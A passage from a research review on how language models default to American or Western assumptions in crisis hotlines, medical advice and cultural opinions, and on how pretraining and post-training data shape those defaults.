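The study's scores are a poor guide to how serious the problem is. All five models averaged above 4.5 out of 5, partly because 60% of the messages did not describe a crisis. The scoring rules for suicidal messages reserve full marks for answers that offer help suited to the user's location. However, the automatic judge, GPT-4o mini, received only the message, its category and the answer, so it could not detect when an American number would be useless to the sender. A model could therefore score well while sending everyone to the same country's helpline.

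Researchers can also treat an American answer as the standard. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* and cited a comparison of seven chatbots in 2023 and 2024 as evidence that answers are improving. One improvement was more emphasis on 988, the crisis line number in the United States and Canada, which doesn't help a user in Poland. The reviewers found no cross-cultural evaluation in any of the 11 studies.

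Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in crisis. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, according to *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026). A model that has improved in this way could still give a user the crisis line number for the wrong country.

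### Fixed screens and targeted training

A product can give the right crisis hotline number wherever its model's training data came from, if the app, rather than the model, supplies the number. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong. When a message contains an expression such as "suicidal", "death" or "giving up", the app suspends the model's text and shows a fixed screen with crisis hotlines that the user can dial directly.

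This is easy for an app whose users all live in one city. A global chatbot would need the user's location and a separate list for each country. Keyword lists also miss indirect messages. In one example from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, a user who had drafted a farewell letter asked what else to do before being "gone", and GPT-4o mini replied with a checklist for leaving a job. That message contains none of the three expressions above, so a filter that used only those would not have shown the hotlines either.

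Developers can also shape crisis replies in post-training. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small model for Tamil speakers, trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, 58% of them Tamil. A volunteer wrote a test made up of messages from people in distress, and the team used the model's failures to write new training conversations. To be chosen as the final version, a model also had to reply acceptably to these messages, among other conditions.

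The method can change what a model says in a crisis without adding to its pretraining corpus. It is less clear how well it works on new messages. The test had only ten items, and some training conversations match two of them, so the developers don't count a good result as independent evidence. They also warn users not to rely on the model for medical or crisis advice.

### National guidelines and traditional medicine

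The guidelines that turn medical knowledge into advice often differ between countries, even though how a drug acts on the body doesn't depend on the patient's nationality. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, which weakens bones. American guidelines combine a bone scan with a risk calculator that uses about ten facts about the patient. The calculator used in German-speaking countries takes about 50, in addition to the scan, age and gender. Doctors in both places are trying to find patients with a high risk of fractures, and they rely on much the same research.

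Screening for bowel cancer also varies by country. According to Bui and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not reliably recommend the screening appropriate to a given country. The problem lies in the answers ChatGPT gives when it knows the country, so it would remain even if every user named theirs.

*AfriMed-QA* (2024), which tested models on medical questions from Africa, gives other reasons why the correct answer can depend on location. Some communities may need to vaccinate children earlier or later than usual because clinics are hard to reach. A skin condition can look different on darker skin. Cancer patients often see a doctor much later than in Western countries, which changes what the doctor should do at the first visit. The researchers suggest that these differences make the questions harder for models trained mainly on Western medical data, though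 they did not test this by changing the training data.

*Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested medical models that had been trained to follow instructions, using multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions from a dataset of African herbal treatments. According to a summary by Bui and colleagues, when the prompt contained no worked examples, the models kept defaulting to Western treatments, even where local health systems would prescribe something else. Bui and colleagues also report that roughly 80% of people in Africa rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care.

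A preference for Western treatments could come from a shortage of African text, from the medical evidence, or from post-training that rewards cautious, well-documented advice. Recommending a tested malaria drug over a herbal remedy is better advice, even if the remedy is more common where the patient lives. The preference is more clearly a failure when the model can't answer a user who asks what a local healer would prescribe, or whether a herb she already takes is safe with her tablets.

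The default can also be non-Western. Tibetan medicine has patients in China, Mongolia, Bhutan, Nepal and India. *TreeProbe* (2026), which tests what models know about it, says that models without this knowledge tend to fall back on Western medicine or Traditional Chinese Medicine. The second error resembles OLMo-7B's tendency to describe South Koreans as wearing kimonos. In both cases the model seems to fill a gap with something from a better-documented neighbour.

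Adding cultural details to a prompt can make a model's medical answers less accurate. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) added details such as Ramadan fasting or a traditional festival to medical questions. The models' accuracy fell, even though a clinician had checked that the correct answers stayed the same. A good medical model therefore has to use a patient's country when it affects the advice and ignore it otherwise. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates these two kinds of question.

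### When the marking scheme is American

Some apparent errors arise because the test itself assumes a particular country. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) studied Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health in local languages. They scored its answers with HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions with detailed marking criteria.

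HealthBench gave low marks to some answers that local doctors would consider safe and useful. It penalised answers based on Indian laws or prices because its criteria assumed an American user. Bui and colleagues mention two examples from the study: diet advice lost marks because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and breastfeeding advice did because it left out American federal law.

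A developer who chose between two versions of a model by their HealthBench scores would tend to pick the one that gave more American answers. Training the model to score well on HealthBench would also strengthen an American default, whatever the corpus contained. Dey and colleagues still found HealthBench useful for identifying real weaknesses in Myna Bolo. They recommend keeping it and adding checks that credit answers that are correct in the user's region.

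The fish list is the closest these studies come to everyday household safety. Wong's design would also work for questions about where a baby should sleep. Many Japanese parents sleep next to their babies, while American paediatricians advise against sharing a bed. A researcher could ask the same question in several languages, with and without naming a location, and see whether the model changes its advice or only its tone. As with herbal medicine, a difference wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because a common custom can still be risky.

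### Real health conversations in four countries

The tests so far used questions that researchers wrote or selected. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found 15,555 conversations about health, dating from December 2022 to February 2026.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. The researchers called a conversation high-risk if any of its rated answers scored 3 or lower. The last column of the table shows in how many health conversations users asked for general information rather than help with, for example, a symptom or an illness.

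| Country | Health conversations | High-risk (%) | General information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5 | 31.0 |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6 | 48.9 |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3 | 31.2 |

About one conversation in five was high-risk. The share was 40–48% for questions about managing a known condition, 33–40% for questions about symptoms, and 8–12% for general information. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. In one case, it advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

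These figures are good evidence that people in the four countries receive risky advice. They don't show that the geography of the training data is the cause, because the study has no comparison with users in the United States or Europe. If a fifth of American health conversations were also high-risk, the cause would have to be more general. The differences between the four countries also add little evidence that geography is the cause. Nigeria had the lowest rate, probably because Nigerians asked more general questions, even though very few of the pages in C4 came from Nigerian servers.

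The researchers also did not check whether ChatGPT had assumed the wrong country. None of their five failure categories covers foreign guidelines, unavailable medicines or the wrong emergency number. The 61 cases of incorrect advice could include both such mistakes and errors that would be dangerous anywhere. The automatic judge may also have missed some of the country-related mistakes, or marked down advice that suits local conditions, as HealthBench did in India.

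Much of the risk came from answers that ignored what users had already revealed about their health. When the researchers had Gemini rate the answers to these users again with that information included, about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, since exercise or fasting that is harmless for most people can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

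The high-risk share also rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. If a shortage of local text were the main problem, newer models should have done better, since they probably learned from more text. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less often and sustain longer conversations. Longer conversations would raise the share even if each answer were equally safe, because a single low score makes the whole conversation high-risk.

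An experiment can show that an assumed country causes harm only if it changes the country and keeps everything else the same. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2025 study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues that did something similar with patients' social identities. Across more than 1.7 million answers, changing only the identity altered the models' advice on urgency, tests and referrals. The patients were invented, so a stronger test would use real questions like the ones from these four countries, vary only the stated location, and have doctors from each place rate the answers.

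## What later training does to cultural content

The chatbots that gave American crisis lines had all been through post-training, so their defaults may come more from that stage than from the geography of their pretraining data. One way to investigate this is to look at what the post-training data contains. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, did this in *The Culture Funnel* (2026).

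### Tagging 5.6 million samples

The researchers had Command A, a Cohere model, label 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets by subject, task, place and cultural content, while a separate program identified the language. The categories of cultural content were facts about a culture, opinions and values, conduct in a particular situation, stereotypes, and a general category for cases such as a wedding budget in rupees. A question about what gift to take to a wedding in Egypt counted as cultural, but "Tell me about Mount Everest" did not.

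| Dataset | Use in training | Samples tagged | Cultural (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers to instructions | 1,510,000 | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Comparisons of better and worse answers | 62,000 | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning, mostly mathematics | 110,000 | 0.8 |

To check the tagger, three people per language labelled 100 prompts in six languages, with Chinese in both its scripts. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The tagger's agreement with the majority on whether a prompt concerned a particular place was 0.49 in Korean and at least 0.85 in the other languages. Its agreement on culture ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. People agreed with each other about as weakly (0.24 to 0.57). Some of this disagreement is probably about which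 kind of culture a prompt involves, so the overall cultural share may be more reliable than these scores suggest. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to 0.8%, but they could affect which of Dolci and UltraFeedback ranks higher.

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline through the training stages, but their figures rise from Dolci to UltraFeedback. Their 65% figure for CulturaX is also probably too high for a real pretraining mix. They sampled 100,000 English documents and about 10,000 in each other language, so English makes up only about 12% of the sample. The cultural share rose at first as they added other languages to the English documents, which suggests that a mostly English corpus would score lower.

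Another difficulty is that the researchers tagged whole documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts in the later datasets. A long web page has more chances to mention a festival than a one-line question does. The researchers reasonably assume that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, but a prompt with no cultural content can get one too. They told the tagger to treat "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" as not cultural, yet Wong's experiment with headache symptoms suggests that advice on where to seek care can follow one country's habits.

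Prompts that name no culture and captions that name no place probably have the most influence on a model's defaults. A low share of explicitly cultural examples therefore shows that post-training includes little about topics such as Egyptian weddings, but not how far the answers in the rest of the data lean toward American life.

### How far mathematics and code explain the fall

Mathematics and code make up half of the Dolci sample but less than 0.1% of the CulturaX sample. Mathematics alone makes up 89% of the OpenThoughts sample. The table shows what percentage of each of the two larger samples each subject makes up, and what percentage of that subject's content the tagger labelled as cultural.

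| Subject | Share of CulturaX | Cultural | Share of Dolci | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (recipes, blogs and so on) | 41.2 | 74.2 | 16.3 | 27.5 |
| Humanities and arts | 13.2 | 88.3 | 8.1 | 49.0 |
| Social sciences | 13.0 | 87.3 | 3.6 | 39.5 |
| Technology | 10.5 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 18.3 | 42.1 | 3.4 |
| Code | 0.02 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.1 |

The change of subjects can't explain the whole fall, because the cultural share is also lower within each subject. By a rough calculation from the full set of subjects, Dolci's cultural share would be 35% if it kept its own mix of subjects but had CulturaX's cultural share within each, and 26% if it had CulturaX's mix but kept its own share within each. The mix of subjects therefore accounts for between a quarter and just over half of the fall from 65% to 12%, depending on the calculation. Much of the rest could come from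 comparing whole pages with short prompts.

Adding mathematics to post-training doesn't delete what a model has already learned about weddings. Sahu and colleagues do warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning, but they say they don't know how much of this happens. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested whether compassion toward animals survives later training. The researchers taught models this value in "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training. Further training in helpfulness weakened it, while training on code preserved it. If knowledge of customs behaves in the same way, ordinary chat data may weaken it more than code does. However, compassion is an attitude, while knowing how many flowers to bring a host is factual knowledge, so the finding may not apply to customs.

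### More languages and more places

As Sahu and colleagues added languages to their count, the number of places in the data kept growing, but the cultural share levelled off. How people made a dataset seems to matter more than how many languages it has. Translating the same mathematics problem into 50 languages, for example, adds 50 samples but nothing about local customs. The Aya Dataset, for which contributors around the world wrote prompts in their own languages, covers 109 languages and is 68% cultural, while Dolci covers 114 and is 12% cultural.

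India is the most common place in the cultural samples of both CulturaX and Dolci. The CulturaX sample took 10,000 documents from each language, which may have helped India because it has many written languages, while most of Latin America shares one set of Spanish documents with Spain. Only one South American country is among the 50 most common places in CulturaX.

Coverage is uneven within languages too. Spain accounts for 31.5% of the Spanish-language cultural samples that have a place label, and Mexico for 13.5%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Repeating text in a language, as Google's researchers did for image models, would not change these proportions.

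### Training with the tags

The researchers also tested whether the tags could help a model learn. They trained the base version of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on 3.1 million samples from an expanded, translated version of Dolci. In a second run, they added the tags to the end of each prompt and the start of each answer, removing many at random so that the model would also learn to work without them.

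Accuracy on NormAd, the test with etiquette stories from 75 countries, rose from 65.4% to 73.4%. It also rose from 41.3% to 47.3% on a test of social stereotypes and from 44.9% to 47.2% on a general knowledge test. Mathematics scores stayed the same. On BLEnD, which asks for facts about everyday life in different countries, accuracy fell from 30.0% to 29.0%. Training a finished chat model further on only the cultural samples worked less well, raising NormAd accuracy by 0.2 points and lowering mathematics scores by 5.0 points.

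When the researchers asked the model to reason before answering, the NormAd gain reversed. The version with tags scored 64.7% across languages, compared with 68.6% for the version without. This limits the result's practical value, because many current models reason first. The tags also covered subject, task and place, so the gain may not come from the cultural tags. Each score comes from a single run.

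The experiment improved the model's judgments about etiquette but not its knowledge of everyday facts, and it did so by adding labels and no new cultural text. That result looks more like a model making better use of information it already had, even though the study's full title includes the claim that "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data".

### Opinions before and after post-training

Testing the same model before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, did this with models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are small and old by current standards. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and calculated

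agreement = 1 − JSD(model's answer probabilities, country's answer shares)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when they have no answers in common.

Llama 2's agreement with Americans was 0.3 percentage points higher than with Jordanians before post-training and 4.5 points higher afterwards. The American lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Agreement with Nigerians went from 2.5 points higher than with Americans to 3.5 points lower, and the other models showed the same reversal. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to Americans.

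This suggests that post-training made the models lean further toward American opinions. But base models are often poor at multiple-choice questions and may spread their probability almost evenly over the options. Such a model's answers would look most like those of whichever country's opinions are most evenly divided, even if the model had learned nothing about that country.

Ryan and colleagues' results on English dialects are similarly hard to interpret. They asked models to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. The base models were right only about 5% to 8% of the time for every group. After post-training, the gap between dialects reached 17.1 points. Post-training may have created the gap, or it may have made the models good enough at the task for an existing gap to appear.

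Ryan and colleagues also tested whether Starling, one of the chat models, had picked up the country preferences of its reward model, a separate program that scored answers during training. They had the reward model rank countries on 554 questions, such as which has the best flag, and its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 poll (a correlation of 0.93). Starling's preferences did not shift to match that ranking and stayed close to those of its base model. The researchers conclude that post-training leaves pretrained preferences in place on subjects its prompts don't cover.

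In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, at each stage of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. The model received short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, each naming the respondent's country, and predicted their answers to six questions. Ziaei divided the spread of the predictions by the spread of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the answers did.

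| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction training | 51.2 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model varied its answers equally for both groups of countries. After instruction training, its answers for Nigerians or Indonesians were much more uniform than its answers for Germans. This is good evidence that post-training can reduce the variety of a model's answers more for some societies than for others. It doesn't show that the base model represented Nigerians well, since always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time. Some of the base model's variety may have been noise, although its overall distribution of answers was the closest to people's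 of any model tested. The effect isn't universal, since models from the Qwen 3.5 9B family had almost no gap.

One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o's answers did not vary, and a Tulu model trained further on survey data answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Answering 1 for everyone is a mistake as a prediction, but most developers would want a model to give that answer as advice. Some loss of variety therefore probably results from deliberate choices about what a model should say.

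All of Ziaei's prompts named a country, so the results show how models answer when given a country rather than how they answer by default. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used prompts that asked for a view without assigning the model a persona. They trained the same base models on two instruction datasets and tracked their positions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an OpenAI model, a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, that probability rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. Most of the shift toward neutrality came within the first tenth of training. Standard preference training then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions.

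The choice of instruction data can change which opinions a model expresses, even when its pretraining stays the same. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining corpus, so they can't say whether pretraining or instruction tuning matters more.

Post-training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its own data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments that mixed the majority opinions of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0% to 100%. On questions the training data covered, the models favoured the larger side by more than its share of the data. This held even when the researchers used the models' full answer probabilities, so it was not just an effect of picking the most likely answer. The earlier formula for defaults would therefore understate the effect of a skewed post-training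 set.

A second round of instruction training on balanced data brought models back to the middle, but preference training on the same data left strong preferences largely intact. Preferences also passed from one model to another through training data that contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train one model on another's answers, so even data that a tagger labels as non-cultural might pass on a cultural default. The study did not test whether preferences about countries spread this way.

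The direction of change also varies between models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction training made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to put personal preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral follow the norms more.

### Fine-tuning data in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese

If post-training can change a model's cultural behaviour, developers will want to know which data to use. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule for choosing it. They collected 9 to 13 datasets each in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, including news, exams and social media posts. They trained a separate copy of each of three small models (from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families) on each dataset, then tested the copies on cultural facts, values and norms.

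The researchers measured properties of every dataset, such as variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning between examples. They used principal component analysis, the method behind the cultural map, to reduce these measures to three components. For each component, they took five datasets per language and trained the models on high-scoring examples, low-scoring examples, or the same number of random ones. This gave 15 comparisons with random selection for each selection rule.

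In Japanese, choosing examples that scored high on the first component, which mainly reflects meaning, beat random selection in eight comparisons, tied in six and lost in one. In Arabic, choosing examples that scored high on the third component, mainly a measure of vocabulary, beat random selection nine times and lost twice. But choosing low-scoring examples on the same component won eight times and lost three times, so a developer can hardly use the result to decide which examples to choose. The Chinese results were weaker and came from smaller selections. The researchers tried 18 selection rules, so a few would probably look good by chance.

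The same data could also have opposite effects on different models. One selection from CIDAR, an Arabic dataset designed to be culturally relevant, produced DeepSeek's largest improvement in Arabic and Llama's largest decline. The three models differ in design and earlier post-training as well as in their pretraining corpora, so the comparison doesn't identify the reason.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

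A summary of the tagging study, Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026), questions the common assumption that a model already has enough cultural knowledge and only needs the right prompt or further training to use it. This objection is sound for customs missing from the data, because no prompt can bring out an arbitrary rule that a model has never encountered. Models' failure to reproduce the differences between Algerian and Saudi norms may be an example.

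But models can also have relevant knowledge and not use it, as the tests of taarof and of advice in Arabic showed. In both cases, adding web pages to the corpus would have been an inefficient fix. Fanar's extra Arabic pretraining, for example, made little difference on its own.

These positions are compatible, because one model can lack information about Algerian etiquette and also fail to use the information it has about Iran. The disagreement is over how many cultural errors have each cause. If the information is missing, developers need new text or an outside source, such as a helpline list matched to the user's location. If it is present but unused, better prompts or post-training may be enough.

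Researchers also disagree about which stage of training has more influence on a model's habits. The best experiment on this question concerns errors of reasoning rather than culture. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained separate copies of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when told its survival rate rather than its death rate. The finished models resembled those with the same pretraining more than those with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the models formed groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03.

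The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases, and they found the same pattern with Llama 2 and Mistral. Both groupings were loose, though, and OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two safety studies that support the conclusion, having found that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later. The stances that Bhatia and colleagues measured changed easily with the instruction data, so pretraining may have a more lasting effect on habits of reasoning than on opinions about issues such as immigration, and customs could resemble either.

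### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could adapt the design by Itzhak and colleagues to test cultural defaults. They would train identical models on two corpora, one mostly American and one more evenly mixed across countries. They would then post-train one copy of each model on American data and another on mixed data, and ask all four versions about customs without naming a country. For example, the models trained on the American corpus might give the American answer 80% of the time after American post-training and 70% after mixed post-training, while those trained on the mixed corpus might give it 50% and 40% of the time. The corpus would then account for a difference of 30 percentage points and post-training for 10. Itzhak and colleagues consider repeated pretraining too expensive, but small models would be enough for a first test.

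Researchers could run a cheaper test on an open model such as Olmo 3 by questioning it after each training stage, with and without naming a country. If only the answers without a named country became more American, post-training would have changed the model's default but left its knowledge of other countries' customs usable. If the answers about named countries also got worse, the researchers could briefly retrain the model on a few customs and test it on others. If its answers about those other customs quickly improved, that would suggest the model had kept the knowledge but stopped using it.

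Researchers could test whether later training can make up for missing text by pretraining two models, one on the full data and one on the same data without any document that links a particular custom to its country. Both models would then receive the same post-training, which would not mention the custom. The custom should be arbitrary, such as which colour of flowers to avoid as a gift, so that the models can't infer it from other facts about the country.
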